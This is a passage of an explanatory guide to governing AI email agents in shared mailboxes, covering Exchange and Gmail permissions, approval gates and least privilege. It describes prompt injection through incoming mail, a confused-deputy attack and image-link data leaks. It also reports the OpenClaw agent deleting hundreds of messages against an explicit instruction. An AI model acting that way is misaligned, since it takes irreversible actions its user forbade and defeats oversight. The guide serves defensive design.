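# Governance and human oversight of AI email automation in organisations

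## What AI does in a shared mailbox

A shared mailbox is an email account that several staff read and answer on behalf of a team or function. Addresses such as enquiries@, accounts@ or reception@ usually lead to one. Organisations use shared mailboxes so that the public needs only one address and work continues when someone is away. Some organisations now connect AI systems to these mailboxes to sort mail, draft replies and sometimes send them. Governance here means deciding in advance what the AI may read and do, which actions need a person's approval, how staff monitor its work, and who answers for it.

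In Exchange, the Microsoft mail system behind Outlook, staff open a shared mailbox from their own accounts, under permissions that an administrator grants. Microsoft's *About shared mailboxes* tells administrators to keep sign-in to the mailbox's own account blocked. Full Access lets a person open the mailbox. According to Microsoft's *Manage permissions for recipients in Exchange Online*, Send As and Send on Behalf let a person send mail that appears to come from it. Up to 25 people can use one mailbox, and the organisation cannot stop any of them from deleting messages. Google has no exact equivalent, so teams that use Google tend to share a delegated Gmail account or a Google Groups inbox.

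It is hard to tell who did what in a shared mailbox. A supplier who receives a reply sent from accounts@ under Send As cannot see who wrote it. Colleagues can see that a message has been read or has disappeared from the inbox, but not who did it. An administrator may be able to reconstruct events from server logs, but the team does not see those in its daily work and relies on habits such as initials and colour categories. An AI system in the same mailbox adds another source of unattributed actions.

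### Rules, assistants and agents

Mailboxes were automated long before AI was used in them. An inbox rule pairs a condition with an action, such as moving a message to the Invoices folder if its subject contains "Invoice". Microsoft explains that a rule applies only to mail that arrives after someone creates it. An auto-reply sends the same text to everyone. Both are predictable but crude. The rule above would also move a message with the subject "Please ignore yesterday's invoice" to the Invoices folder.

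The newer systems use a language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text that produces a written response to the text it receives. It can handle unexpected wordings, but for the same reason, nobody can predict exactly what it will do with a given message.

An AI email assistant summarises or drafts when a staff member asks, and leaves the action to that person. An AI email agent starts working when mail arrives, and labels, forwards, answers or deletes it without being asked. Microsoft's *Mission 04*, a training exercise for people who build agents, distinguishes interactive agents, which start when a user sends a message, from autonomous agents, which start when an outside event occurs, such as a new email arriving.

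Several current products fall between the two definitions. For example, a person types an instruction to archive a colleague's unread messages, and the system does it at once. The system takes an instruction as an assistant would, then carries out the action itself as an agent would. For an organisation deciding what to allow, the action probably matters more than how it began, since losing a message does the same harm either way. Still, someone who has just given an instruction is at least there to notice a bad result.

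### The path of one message

Suppose a supplier emails accounts@ to ask when the firm will pay an invoice, and an AI agent handles the message. The process in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, is fairly typical.

The person who builds the agent first chooses the event that triggers it. Devaney's practitioner's guide, *Copilot Studio*, uses the arrival of a new email in a shared mailbox. Filters can narrow the trigger. For example, the recruitment agent in Microsoft's training exercise starts only on messages that have "Application" in the subject line and carry an attachment. If several messages arrive at once in a busy mailbox, the trigger may run once for the whole batch, so the builder has to change a setting to get one run per message.

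The trigger then sends the agent a payload, which is text or structured data with details of the event and, optionally, the builder's instructions for handling it. The supplier's message does not contain enough information to answer the question, so the agent also retrieves earlier messages in the thread, the invoice record and perhaps the firm's payment policy. The model receives all of this as text, with the supplier's words alongside the builder's instructions. Mixing them makes prompt injection possible, where an AI system treats text in an email or document as an instruction, against the wishes of the people it works for.

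The model then outputs a request to use a tool, and may also write the wording of a reply. A tool is an action that other software can carry out, and the request fills in the details, such as which thread to reply to and what text to send. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, the agent can select only from actions its author has defined. Microsoft also advises builders to keep a sequence below 15 actions or topics, because complex agents can struggle to run long sequences reliably.

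The model's request changes nothing in the mailbox until ordinary software executes it as a tool call. An organisation that wants a person to decide can add an approval gate before this step, which blocks the action until a named person approves it.

The tool call needs credentials, which set the access scope, meaning the mailboxes, folders, data and actions open to the system. Under delegated access, the system acts with the permissions of a signed-in person. Under application access, it acts under its own identity, with no person signed in. Copilot Studio's triggers have used the credentials of whoever built the agent, and every action in an unattended agent has to use them too, so the agent may act on its builder's authority when the builder is away. That has begun to change. A Microsoft notice republished by the IT firm itelio gives 30 July 2026 as the start of the public preview for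 triggers that run on end users' credentials.

Finally, the reply goes out, and the supplier sees a message from accounts@. Copilot Studio records the agent's triggers and reactions step by step on an activity page. An audit log is a stricter record that the AI cannot alter. It shows what the AI read, proposed and did, and who approved it.

### The actions, in order of consequence

Anthropic's *Gmail* lists 24 tools in the single connector that links Claude, Anthropic's AI, to Gmail. They include tools to search threads, label messages, create drafts, forward, reply, send, move mail to the trash and create filters (Gmail's name for mailbox rules). The main actions, sorted by consequence, are as follows.

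| Action | Example in accounts@ | Can staff undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Open a supplier's message and bank details | No; the content may already sit in a log or chat history |
| Label | Mark a complaint as a routine query | Yes, but the complaint may wait unanswered until someone notices |
| Draft | Write a reply and leave it unsent | Yes; staff discard it and nothing has left |
| Forward | Pass the thread to an outside adviser | Not once it has left the organisation |
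| Send | Promise the supplier payment on Friday | No; a correction can follow, but the supplier may have relied on the promise |
| Delete | Put a payment reminder in the trash | Usually, for a limited time, if someone knows it is missing |
| Change a mailbox rule | Divert all later mail from one sender | The rule, yes; its effects on mail in the meantime, only in part |

The middle of the order is debatable. Deletion is often easier to reverse than sending, but it ranks higher because it is harder to detect. A customer who gets a wrong answer may well write back, whereas a reminder deleted before staff see it goes unnoticed until the next one, if one comes. A rule change comes last because one action affects every later message that fits the condition, and if the rule forwards mail outside the organisation, it repeats an irreversible act each time. Anthropic's list includes a tool to create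 a filter but none to remove one, so a person has to remove a faulty filter.

An organisation can sort the AI's actions into action tiers by their likely harm and how easily staff can undo them, with one oversight rule for each tier. The same type of action can fall into different tiers. For example, forwarding a message to a colleague and forwarding it to a stranger can belong in different tiers, even though the AI uses the same tool for both.

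### What the products do in late 2026

In spring 2026, Microsoft brought its assistant, Copilot Chat, to shared mailboxes in Outlook and to delegated mailboxes, which one person owns but others may open. Microsoft (2026) listed support desks, HR and finance among the intended users, and scheduled general release from early May to early June for staff with a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence. Classic Outlook for Windows, the older desktop program, did not yet have the feature when Microsoft (2026) updated its notice on 1 May.

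In these mailboxes, Copilot Chat can summarise messages and draft replies. It cannot send, delete, categorise, flag or mark messages as read, apply mailbox rules, or schedule meetings, which Microsoft lists as unsupported and "coming soon". It can access only what the person using it has permission to access, down to individual folders. The chat history goes to that person's primary account, where colleagues who use the same mailbox cannot see it. Microsoft presents this as protection against cross-contamination between users, but it also means that the team has no shared record of what Copilot told one of its members about a customer. Because the feature needs no configuration, a team with licences may have it without anyone in the organisation having decided to introduce it.

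The words "coming soon" matter because Copilot can already archive, move, delete and junk messages by chat command in a person's own mailbox. It shows a confirmation card only when a command affects more than five emails, though it always asks before creating or changing a rule. Microsoft has not announced what threshold would apply in a shared mailbox. If the threshold were the same, one team member could have Copilot delete, without confirmation, five messages that colleagues were working on. Despite the present limit on Copilot Chat, an agent built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio can already act on shared mail.

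ChatGPT can do more than Copilot Chat in the same Outlook mailboxes. According to OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can read messages, mark them as read or unread, move them, and send plain-text email from or on behalf of a shared mailbox. The user connects a Microsoft account that already has access to the mailbox. Administrators separately control the permissions granted in Microsoft's system and the actions enabled in ChatGPT. ChatGPT cannot retrieve attachments from shared mailboxes, which would rule out much of the work in accounts@. iGeeksBlog's *I tried ChatGPT’s new send email feature* describes a version in which the user approves the send action.

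Anthropic's limits on Claude differ between Outlook and Gmail. Its Outlook add-in does not support shared mailboxes. The add-in also never sends mail, because Anthropic does not request the necessary Microsoft permission, so a person has to click Send on every draft. In Gmail, Claude can send, reply and forward. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude needs approval before each of these actions by default, but in Auto mode it can act without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. On its Team and Enterprise plans, the account's owners decide whether members may skip approval.

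Google's Workspace Studio offers something closer to an agent that any office worker could build. A user joins a "starter", such as a new email, to one or more steps. In September, Google (2026) announced a step that replies to email, and gave administrators settings to disable it or to require the user's approval when it might share data outside the organisation. Google warns that a test run takes real actions, so testing a flow that replies to customers can send them mail. Google also has a personal agent, Tasks in Gemini, which was called Gemini Spark until recently. Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini* advertises it as able to draft, send and sort mail, and as free to adults in six countries, including the United States, India and Japan.

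Personal AI tools are one way AI reaches a shared mailbox unannounced. AI tools that staff connect to work accounts without the organisation's approval are called shadow AI. A staff member who can open accounts@ may be able to connect one unless an administrator has blocked such connections.

People's trust in these agents varies with the task. The technology columnist Siegler (2026), in *Blame My AI Agent*, lets several of them sort his inbox and tell him what needs an answer, but he rejects the replies they draft, partly because he wants to know what is sent in his name. He also finds reviewing the drafts tedious. He jokes that the agent is to blame if he has failed to answer someone, but a supplier waiting for a reply from a shared accounts mailbox would probably not accept that excuse.

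### Where opinion divides

There are four positions on how an organisation should govern such systems. One is to have a person approve every outgoing message, however routine. Another is to limit what the AI can read and do under the rule of least privilege, which gives a system only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. A more permissive position is to let the AI answer routine mail by itself while staff monitor the results and an accountable owner, a named person who answers for the system's actions, can stop it. The most restrictive is to keep AI out of sensitive mailboxes, such as those for HR or legal matters, altogether. An organisation can combine these approaches, and many would, so the dispute is largely about which safeguard to rely on most.

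The value of human approval depends largely on whether reviewers catch errors. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, would turn approval into a formality. If no defence reliably stops a hostile email from steering the AI, monitoring may discover a leak only after the data has gone, which strengthens the case for narrowing the AI's access or excluding it outright. The positions also differ on who is responsible for what the AI sends, and whether clicking "approve" shifts that responsibility to the person who clicked. If checking a draft takes nearly as long as writing one, approving every message uses up most of the time the organisation hoped to save.

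## The case for human approval of every outgoing message

Under this position, the AI may read mail and write replies, but a person must approve every message before it is sent, whether it is a one-line acknowledgement or a settlement offer.

Supporters of human approval for every outgoing message start from how hard it is to take back a sent email. According to Microsoft, Outlook can recall a message only if the sender and recipient have work or school accounts in the same organisation and the recipient has not opened it, so a reply from accounts@ to an outside supplier cannot be recalled. Some developers disagree. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) classes sending email as a recoverable action, meaning that the agent goes ahead and the user is notified and can undo the result. For email to outsiders, undoing a send would work only if the mail system held each message for a while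 before releasing it.

A reply from a shared mailbox also commits the organisation. Emailgistics' *Human-in-the-loop email automation* argues that because these replies represent the organisation, a person should give final approval even when the AI's drafts are highly accurate. Mail in these inboxes often leads to billing changes, policy updates or contractual decisions. Emailgistics sells AI-suggested replies with this approval step, and it gives no figures on how many errors the review prevents.

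Finally, the approver has information the system lacks. They may know that an invoice is in dispute, or that the finance director settled the matter by phone that morning. Zoho's *Designing human approval loops for AI email agents* (2026) gives similar examples of mistakes by unsupervised agents, such as quoting an outdated price or replying to a thread that a person has already resolved. Zoho, which sells mailboxes for AI agents, nevertheless recommends approval for only some mail.

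Supporters of approving every message can argue that without human approval, the AI decides which messages are routine without anyone having read them. A wrong acknowledgement does little harm, but if the AI mistook a complaint for a routine query, it would send a routine answer, and no one would see the mistake before the customer did.

### Building the gate

An approval gate should start with AI credentials that lack permission to send. Nylas, which makes email tools for developers, explains that the mail provider rejects any call outside the permissions granted. The limit therefore holds whatever the model outputs. Microsoft's *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared* permission lets an application create, read, update and delete mail in the shared mailboxes its user can open, but not send it. The permissions to withhold, described in Microsoft's *Send Outlook messages from another user*, are *Mail.Send.Shared*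 under delegated access and *Mail.Send* under application access, which lets the application send as any user.

Every Gmail permission that lets an application manage drafts also lets it send. A draft-only limit therefore depends on the software between the model and the mailbox, which its maker can change. Claude's Gmail connector was draft-only until the summer of 2026, although the permission that users granted already covered sending. Timms (2026), in *How to Connect Gmail to Claude*, dates the change to August. Fyxer, which sells a competing assistant, called the limit a design decision rather than a technical barrier. An organisation that wants a firmer limit can keep its Gmail credentials in a separate service of its own that lets the AI create drafts but not send them.

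The draft then waits in a queue beside the message it answers. Zoho would also show the reviewer the thread history, the agent's stated reasoning and what will happen once the email is sent. For a payment query in accounts@, the reviewer would need the invoice record and the payment policy that the AI used, because they cannot tell from a fluent reply alone whether it is based on the wrong invoice. The screen should also show every recipient and attachment. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, requires software to build the approval screen from the action itself, never from a separate description. Otherwise a summary such as "reply to supplier" could hide an extra address in the CC field.

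A named person now approves, edits or rejects the draft, but some products don't offer all three options. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how agent systems involve their users, lists several that offer only "allow" or "deny", while LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the user change the details before approving. Without an edit option, a reviewer who spots one wrong date has to reject the draft and rewrite the reply, which, as Zoho points out, defeats the purpose of the agent.

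Approval has to cover the exact text, recipients and attachments of a message, because an agent that can write drafts can usually alter them even after someone has approved them. According to Microsoft's *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026), changing the subject, body or recipients of existing mail will require a higher permission from 31 December 2026, but drafts will remain editable under the ordinary one. In a small team, the simplest protection is for the approver to open the draft in Outlook, read it and click Send personally. For larger volumes of email, a separate service can hold the right to send and accept only approved messages.

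Such a service has several ways to check that nothing has changed. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the system saves a full snapshot of the proposed action, pauses, and executes the snapshot after approval. Schrock uses a hash, a short code that software computes from the content and that changes if even one character does. The approver signs the hash, and the sending service recomputes it and blocks the action if the two differ. *ZeroGate* (2026) adds a rule that each approval works only once. In a single database step, its gate records the decision and marks the approval's unique identifier as used. In a shared mailbox, this would also stop two colleagues from sending the same reply twice.

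EU payment law already contains this rule. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), the payer must see the amount and the payee, and the authentication code is valid only for that payment. Changing the amount or the payee invalidates the code, and the payment provider may accept it only once. The regulation also lets providers skip the check for some remote payments of up to €30 and for payees on a list the payer has approved, so it supports this method of approval better than it supports applying the method to every message.

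If a supplier writes again while a draft reply is waiting, the approved text may no longer be correct, even though nobody has changed it. A careful design would cancel a pending approval whenever a new message arrives in the thread.

Finally, if nobody answers an approval request, it should expire and the email should stay unsent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists three responses to silence: notify the person again, proceed with a safe default, or abort. For outgoing mail, the only safe default is not to send. One open-source approval library, documented on Docs.rs, automatically denies an expired request or passes it to someone else. The right time limit depends on the content. Schrock's example allows 15 minutes for a large bank transfer. A mailbox could allow hours, but a draft that promises payment "today" should expire the same day. When a draft expires, the original message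 should go back to the team as unanswered, because otherwise the customer will never get a reply.

### A gate that exists only as an instruction

It is much easier to tell the model to ask first. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw, an AI agent with access to her email, to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent deleted hundreds of messages anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

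Yue said the arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software compresses earlier text to make room for more, and her instruction was lost. She had not fully worked out the cause, and this is one person's account of one incident. Still, it shows a weakness in the design, because the instruction was text in the model's working memory, while the credentials allowed deletion throughout. Afterwards OpenClaw saved a "hard rule" to its memory to get approval first, which was another instruction. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that speakers debated the incident on the main stage of Mobile World Congress in March.

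Developers can also train a model to ask for confirmation, which is more reliable than telling it to ask in a prompt. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked before 91.0% of relevant actions, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate, and before 99.9% of high-stakes communications. At the higher rate, about one high-stakes message in a thousand would go out unchecked. Models have improved since then, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as circumventing controls. Even so, a model that nearly always asks can still send a message without approval, so an organisation can also give it credentials that don't allow sending.

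### The email agent in the three-pillar paper

Some designs let staff configure the approval gate. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) organises the control of agents around transparency, accountability and trustworthiness. Its example is a customer-service email agent whose gate is defined by four settings. The agent interprets incoming requests, looks up the organisation's information, drafts responses and coordinates follow-up.

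| Setting | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Who | initiator | The request goes to whoever started the task |
| What | approval | That person has to approve the action |
| When | after email is generated | The gate applies once a draft exists |
| How | amp | The request appears in an approval portal |

The paper reproduces the agent's activity log. The agent receives a request to generate and send an email, and a language model writes the text. The software then reads the four settings. A language model searches the log, finds an entry showing that the email exists, and determines that the "when" condition is met. The software identifies the approver, places a work item in the portal and waits. In the example, the approver asks for the event date to be changed to 31 October instead of approving or rejecting the draft, and the model rewrites the email. Under the exact-text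 rule, the second version would need its own approval.

The design comes from an earlier paper, *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026), which argues that approval should be a shared component outside the agents, so that an organisation sets its rules once and applies them to every agent. This is an advantage for a firm with agents in several mailboxes.

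Two of the example's settings would work poorly for a shared mailbox. The first lets a language model decide whether a message needs approval, so a misreading could let one through without review. If every message needs approval, ordinary software can stop every send without interpreting anything. The second makes the "initiator" the approver, but when incoming mail triggers the agent, the initiator is the customer. The organisation would have to assign approval to a role instead.

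Cheng and colleagues do not propose human approval for every message. One of their sample rules requires it for messages to external recipients outside trusted lists, and they expect human involvement to decrease as an agent proves reliable. They describe the email agent as an illustration and have not tested the framework in production.

### Absent, busy and unsuitable approvers

If the only approver for accounts@ is on leave, every draft expires. Cheng and Cheng propose attaching approval to a role and having the system look up who holds it at the time, so that a deputy can take over without anyone rebuilding the workflow. The audit log should still record the individual's name. Shift handovers need the same care, since two colleagues may each assume the other has the draft.

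Queues grow when mail arrives faster than people can read it. If 60 drafts reach one reviewer between nine and ten o'clock and each takes two minutes to check, the last will wait until eleven. Zoho observes that a draft left in a queue for hours only adds a step to a slow process. Cheng and Cheng suggest sending urgent approval requests by text message or Slack, a workplace chat service, but a phone notification has little room for the original email and the invoice record, so these faster approvals may be less informed.

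The approver may also lack the relevant knowledge. A temporary worker covering accounts@ can correct the tone of a reply without knowing that the firm disputes the invoice. Human approval then loses one of its main purposes, which is to add knowledge the system lacks. Routing drafts to specialists helps if the software can identify which drafts need one. For a mailbox that receives varied mail, lack of knowledge seems a more serious problem than an approver's absence, which a rota can solve.

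*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that developers consider automating any type of action that users always approve, and Cheng and Cheng likewise treat repeated approval as a possible sign that the system can decide alone. Supporters of approving every message would object that an unbroken run of approvals looks the same whether the drafts are good or nobody is reading them.

### What the gate does not cover

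Human approval of outgoing messages does not stop the AI from misfiling, archiving or deleting mail. If the AI files a complaint as a newsletter, it writes no draft, so nobody receives an approval request. The Microsoft permission that blocks sending still allows deletion, so an organisation that relies on it needs a separate control on deletion.

Information can also leave without the agent sending an email. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that needs approval to email people outside the organisation but adds one to a meeting instead. The calendar system then sends that person an invitation with the meeting's details. The paper proposes basing the approval requirement on an action's effect, in this case passing information outside the organisation, whichever tool the agent uses. This is sound, but someone has to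 identify every tool that can have that effect, including file sharing and forwarding rules.

An AI email assistant reads an incoming email before anyone reviews its draft reply. When Claude retrieves data through its Google connectors, Anthropic stores that data on its own servers and keeps it with the chat until the user deletes it. A reviewer who rejects the draft stops the reply, but the AI provider already holds a copy of the email that prompted it.

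## The case for limiting what the AI can read and do

Even when a person must approve outgoing mail, the AI can still read, file and delete messages. Supporters of least privilege would restrict those actions too, by withholding the credentials for anything the task does not need. An instruction can drop out of the model's working memory, as Summer Yue's apparently did, and a tired reviewer can approve a bad draft. But the mail server rejects any request outside the AI's permissions, whatever the model outputs.

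Six government cyber security agencies take a similar view. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, calls strict least privilege critical because an agent's privileges determine how much risk it can introduce. One of its examples of excessive access is an email assistant that has write access to any inbox. In another, hypothetical example, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, then alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action is recorded under the trusted agent's name. Attackers did something similar in 2025 through a sales tool called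 Drift, as described below.

Security specialists call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone with little authority gets a more powerful system to act for them. A shared mailbox is unusually exposed because anyone who knows the address can send text to the agent.

In addition to narrow permissions, the agencies want human approval for high-impact actions, and they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

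### Delegated and application access

Applications usually reach Microsoft 365 mail through Microsoft Graph, the company's programming interface. Under delegated access, an application can read only what both its own permissions and the signed-in person's access allow. Microsoft gives the example of Tom, whose application has permission to read all files but can read only those Tom can already open. Likewise, an assistant cannot read hr@ for a colleague who has no access to it. This limit protects less when the person has broad access. A finance manager who can open accounts@, payroll@ and the director's mailbox may expose all three to an assistant that has permission to read shared mail.

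Under application access, the AI runs without a signed-in user, so no user's own permissions limit what it can read. An application with the *Mail.Read* permission can read every mailbox in the organisation unless an administrator restricts it. Only two senior administrator roles can grant such a permission. Microsoft (2022) acknowledged, when it announced a remedy, that these organisation-wide grants lead to over-privileged applications.

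An agent that answers mail overnight works without a signed-in user. Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* calls delegated access "usually a poor choice" for this kind of automation and suggests application access instead. So the more independently an agent works, the more likely it is to need application access, which covers everyone's mail by default.

### Permissions to read, change and send

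Microsoft divides application access to mail into separate permissions. These are the ones that matter most for a shared mailbox:

| Permission | What it allows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| *Mail.ReadBasic* | Read details such as sender and subject | Message bodies, previews and attachments |
| *Mail.Read* | Read whole messages | Changing or sending mail |
| *Mail.ReadWrite* | Create, read, update and delete mail | Sending |
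| *Mail.Send* | Send as any user | Reading |
| *MailboxSettings.ReadWrite* | Change mailbox settings, including inbox rules | Reading or sending mail |

An agent that suggests which colleague should handle each message might need only the *Mail.ReadBasic* permission, which would keep it from receiving the bank details in a supplier's email. To move messages, it needs *Mail.ReadWrite*, which also allows deletion. An organisation that wants the agent only to file messages therefore has to put its own software between the model and the mailbox, as it would to limit an agent to writing drafts in Gmail.

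Microsoft also offers bundled permissions, such as the "Application Exchange Full Access" role, which covers reading, deleting and sending email, as well as settings, calendars and contacts. Using the bundle saves an administrator some work, but an agent that answers payment queries doesn't need most of those permissions.

### Confining an application to one mailbox

The remedy is role-based access control for applications in Exchange. Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online* explains how an administrator links an application to a role, such as reading mail, and to a management scope, which is a filter that selects mailboxes. For accounts@, the commands would look roughly like this:

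```
New-ServicePrincipal -AppId <app ID> -ObjectId <object ID>
    -DisplayName "Accounts reader"

New-ManagementScope -Name "Accounts mailbox"
    -RecipientRestrictionFilter "Alias -eq 'accounts'"

New-ManagementRoleAssignment -App <app ID>
    -Role "Application Mail.Read"
    -CustomResourceScope "Accounts mailbox"
```

*New-ServicePrincipal* points Exchange to the application's existing identity in Entra, Microsoft's system for accounts and sign-in. *New-ManagementScope* selects the mailbox, and *New-ManagementRoleAssignment* grants the role there. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use RBAC for Applications to Control App Use of the Mail.Send Permission* gives a worked example that uses the same method to let an application send from a single mailbox. It recommends running the filter on its own first to check that it returns the right mailbox.

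Exchange adds the new scoped grant to any permissions the application already has in Entra. If Entra still gives it *Mail.Read* for the whole organisation, the application can read every mailbox despite the scope, so the administrator has to remove the Entra grant. Microsoft's test command ignores Entra grants, so it can report that payroll@ is out of scope when the application can still read it. A more convincing test is to use the application's own credentials to try to open a mailbox it should not reach.

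Exchange caches permissions, so a change can take between 30 minutes and two hours to reach the application. The test command bypasses the cache and shows the new setting at once. Because of the delay, removing a role is too slow as an emergency stop, so whoever is responsible for the agent also needs a way to switch off the software that runs it.

The scope can select only whole mailboxes, so if accounts@ has a folder of salary disputes, an application with *Mail.Read* for accounts@ can read it. The team would need to move those emails to another mailbox before connecting the AI.

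Microsoft has offered this control since December 2022. More than three years later, Office 365 for IT Pros found that many scripts still used *Mail.Send* without restriction, possibly because their developers did not know they could limit it. Least privilege depends on administrators taking a step that the software does not require.

### The name on the message

The Exchange permissions for people and accounts also separate reading from sending. Full Access lets an account read a mailbox but not send from it, while Send As and Send on Behalf allow sending but not reading. An administrator can therefore give an assistant's account one ability without the other.

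Send As hides the real sender because, according to Microsoft, the message's "from" and "sender" fields hold the same value. Under Send on Behalf, the "sender" field keeps the name of the account that sent the message. If an agent had its own user account called "Accounts AI", a supplier would see "Accounts AI on behalf of Accounts", and any reply would still go to the shared mailbox.

Send on Behalf takes some care to set up. Microsoft notes that an account with both Send As and Send on Behalf permissions always uses Send As, and that administrators have to use a command to grant Send on Behalf for shared mailboxes because the Exchange admin centre does not offer it. Messages that an agent sends through the application permission *Mail.Send* come from the mailbox's own account, so the sender's name doesn't show recipients that an agent sent them.

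### Gmail and Google Workspace

Google calls its permissions "scopes". The narrowest scope for reading, *gmail.metadata*, covers labels and headers but not message bodies. The *gmail.readonly* scope covers whole messages and settings, and *gmail.send* allows sending without reading. The *gmail.modify* scope allows an application to read, compose and send messages, but not to bypass the trash to delete them permanently. Google advises developers to request full access only if they need to delete messages this way. A separate scope, *gmail.settings.basic*, covers filters.

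An agent that answers mail but never files it could hold only *gmail.readonly* and *gmail.send*, which would not let it move a payment reminder to the trash. An agent that only labels mail cannot be restricted as narrowly. The *gmail.labels* scope lets it manage the labels themselves, but to apply one to a message it needs *gmail.modify*, which also lets it send mail.

Scopes limit the type of access an application has, and the method of granting them determines whose mail it can reach. OAuth is a standard that lets an account holder authorise an application without giving it a password. Someone signs in to the shared account and approves the request, and the application then receives a token, a digital credential that works only for that account.

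Domain-wide delegation lets an application access the data of all users in an organisation. Google's *Control API access with domain-wide delegation* describes how a super administrator authorises a service account, an account for software, to reach this data without the users' consent. The administrator can limit the scopes, but Google's *Domain-wide delegation best practices* explains that scopes do not restrict which users the service account can impersonate. A grant of *gmail.readonly* meant for accounts@ would also let the software read the managing director's mail.

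Google advises organisations to avoid domain-wide delegation if OAuth consent is enough. It usually is for a single shared Gmail account, so a supplier of AI tools that asks for domain-wide delegation in that case should have to explain why. An organisation that agrees can require a second super administrator to approve the grant. It can also avoid downloadable keys, which Google says domain-wide delegation does not need.

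### A separate identity and short-lived credentials

The six agencies want each agent to have its own identity and keys, listed in a register of approved agents. Systems should refuse access to any agent or key not in the register. If two agents share an identity, the logs cannot show which of them sent a message, and revoking the credentials stops both. If an agent uses its builder's identity, as Copilot Studio's triggers have done, it may gain access that the builder needs for unrelated work.

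Entra now offers identities made for agents, and Microsoft blocks many, but not all, high-privilege roles and permissions for them. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) reports an attempt to assign 1,041 permissions across 79 resources to agent identities. Microsoft blocked 97 and allowed 944, including six Graph application permissions that the firm classes as dangerous. Administrators can also use Conditional Access policies to block all agent identities or allow only specific ones. An agent identity makes it easier to see and revoke an agent's permissions, but the organisation still has to choose which ones to grant.

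Credentials should also expire. The agencies recommend replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job ends, and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when they are needed. For accounts@, once someone approves a reply, the service that sends mail could obtain a credential that lasts a few minutes, so a copy stolen that evening would no longer work.

### Limits on what leaves the mailbox

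An AI agent with permission to send from accounts@ can normally email anyone. A recipient allowlist restricts this by checking every address in the To, CC and BCC fields against an approved list and rejecting the whole message if any address fails. Nylas suggests that most agents need only one or two approved domains, which would suit an internal helpdesk better than an accounts team with hundreds of suppliers. It also warns that a domain list does not stop an email to the wrong person at an approved company, and recommends at least 14 days of dry runs, in which the software records the intended recipients but sends nothing.

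When the agent only replies, the software can take the recipient from the original message instead of from the model, so an instruction hidden in an email cannot add an outside address. Nylas's version accepts the addresses in the message's "from" and "reply-to" fields, but the sender fills in both fields, so they do not prove who the sender is. An accounts team would do better to compare the address with its supplier records and send any mismatch to a colleague.

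A sending cap limits how many emails an agent can send if it gets stuck in a loop. Nylas proposes caps of 50 messages an hour and 200 a day for each mailbox. The hourly cap is needed because, as Nylas points out, a runaway agent could use up a daily quota in minutes. Caps do little to prevent leaks, since a single email can contain all of a supplier's bank details.

An email written by the AI can also leak information through an image. To display an image stored on an outside server, an email program requests it from a web address, which can contain text. If the AI puts invoice details in that address, they may reach the server as soon as a colleague opens the draft, before anyone clicks Send. A link can leak information in the same way when someone follows it. Software should remove external images from everything the AI writes and allow links only to approved sites. Removing images causes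 little inconvenience, because a reply about an invoice rarely needs one.

A more demanding measure is to separate reading from acting. The agencies recommend distinct roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them. In accounts@, the reader would process the supplier's email and return only a category and an invoice number. Ordinary software would then look up the invoice and send a standard reply. The sending component never receives the supplier's wording, so prompt injection has a much narrower route to the send tool. This protection depends on restricting what the reader can pass on, because a free-text summary can carry hostile text.

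### One task, two grants

If the AI's task is to tell suppliers when the firm will pay an invoice, an administrator in a hurry might approve the grant on the left. The grant on the right uses the controls above for the same task.

| | Badly scoped | Well scoped |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | One application, shared with a calendar tool | One for the reader and another for the sender |
| Reading | *Mail.ReadWrite* in Entra, for every mailbox | *Mail.Read* in Exchange, for accounts@ only |
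| Sending | *Mail.Send* in Entra, as any user | *Mail.Send* in Exchange, from accounts@ only, held by the sender |
| Deletion | Possible in every mailbox | Not possible |
| Recipients | Anyone | The supplier's recorded address, in reply to its message |
| Volume | The mail provider's own limit | 50 an hour, 200 a day |
| Invoice data | The whole finance system | Status and payment date for one invoice |
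| Credential | A secret that lasts two years | One that expires within the hour |

An agent with either grant would normally give the supplier the same answer. If something went wrong, the agent with the first grant could write to customers as the managing director or delete mail from hr@. The agent with the second could still give suppliers wrong payment dates, up to 50 times an hour, and its reader could still see everything in accounts@.

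The better grant takes longer to build because it needs two applications, a small sending service and accurate supplier records, whereas an administrator can approve the other grant in minutes. A small firm may not have anyone who can build the better one, and would then depend on whatever limits the vendor has built into the product.

### Confidential emails in Copilot

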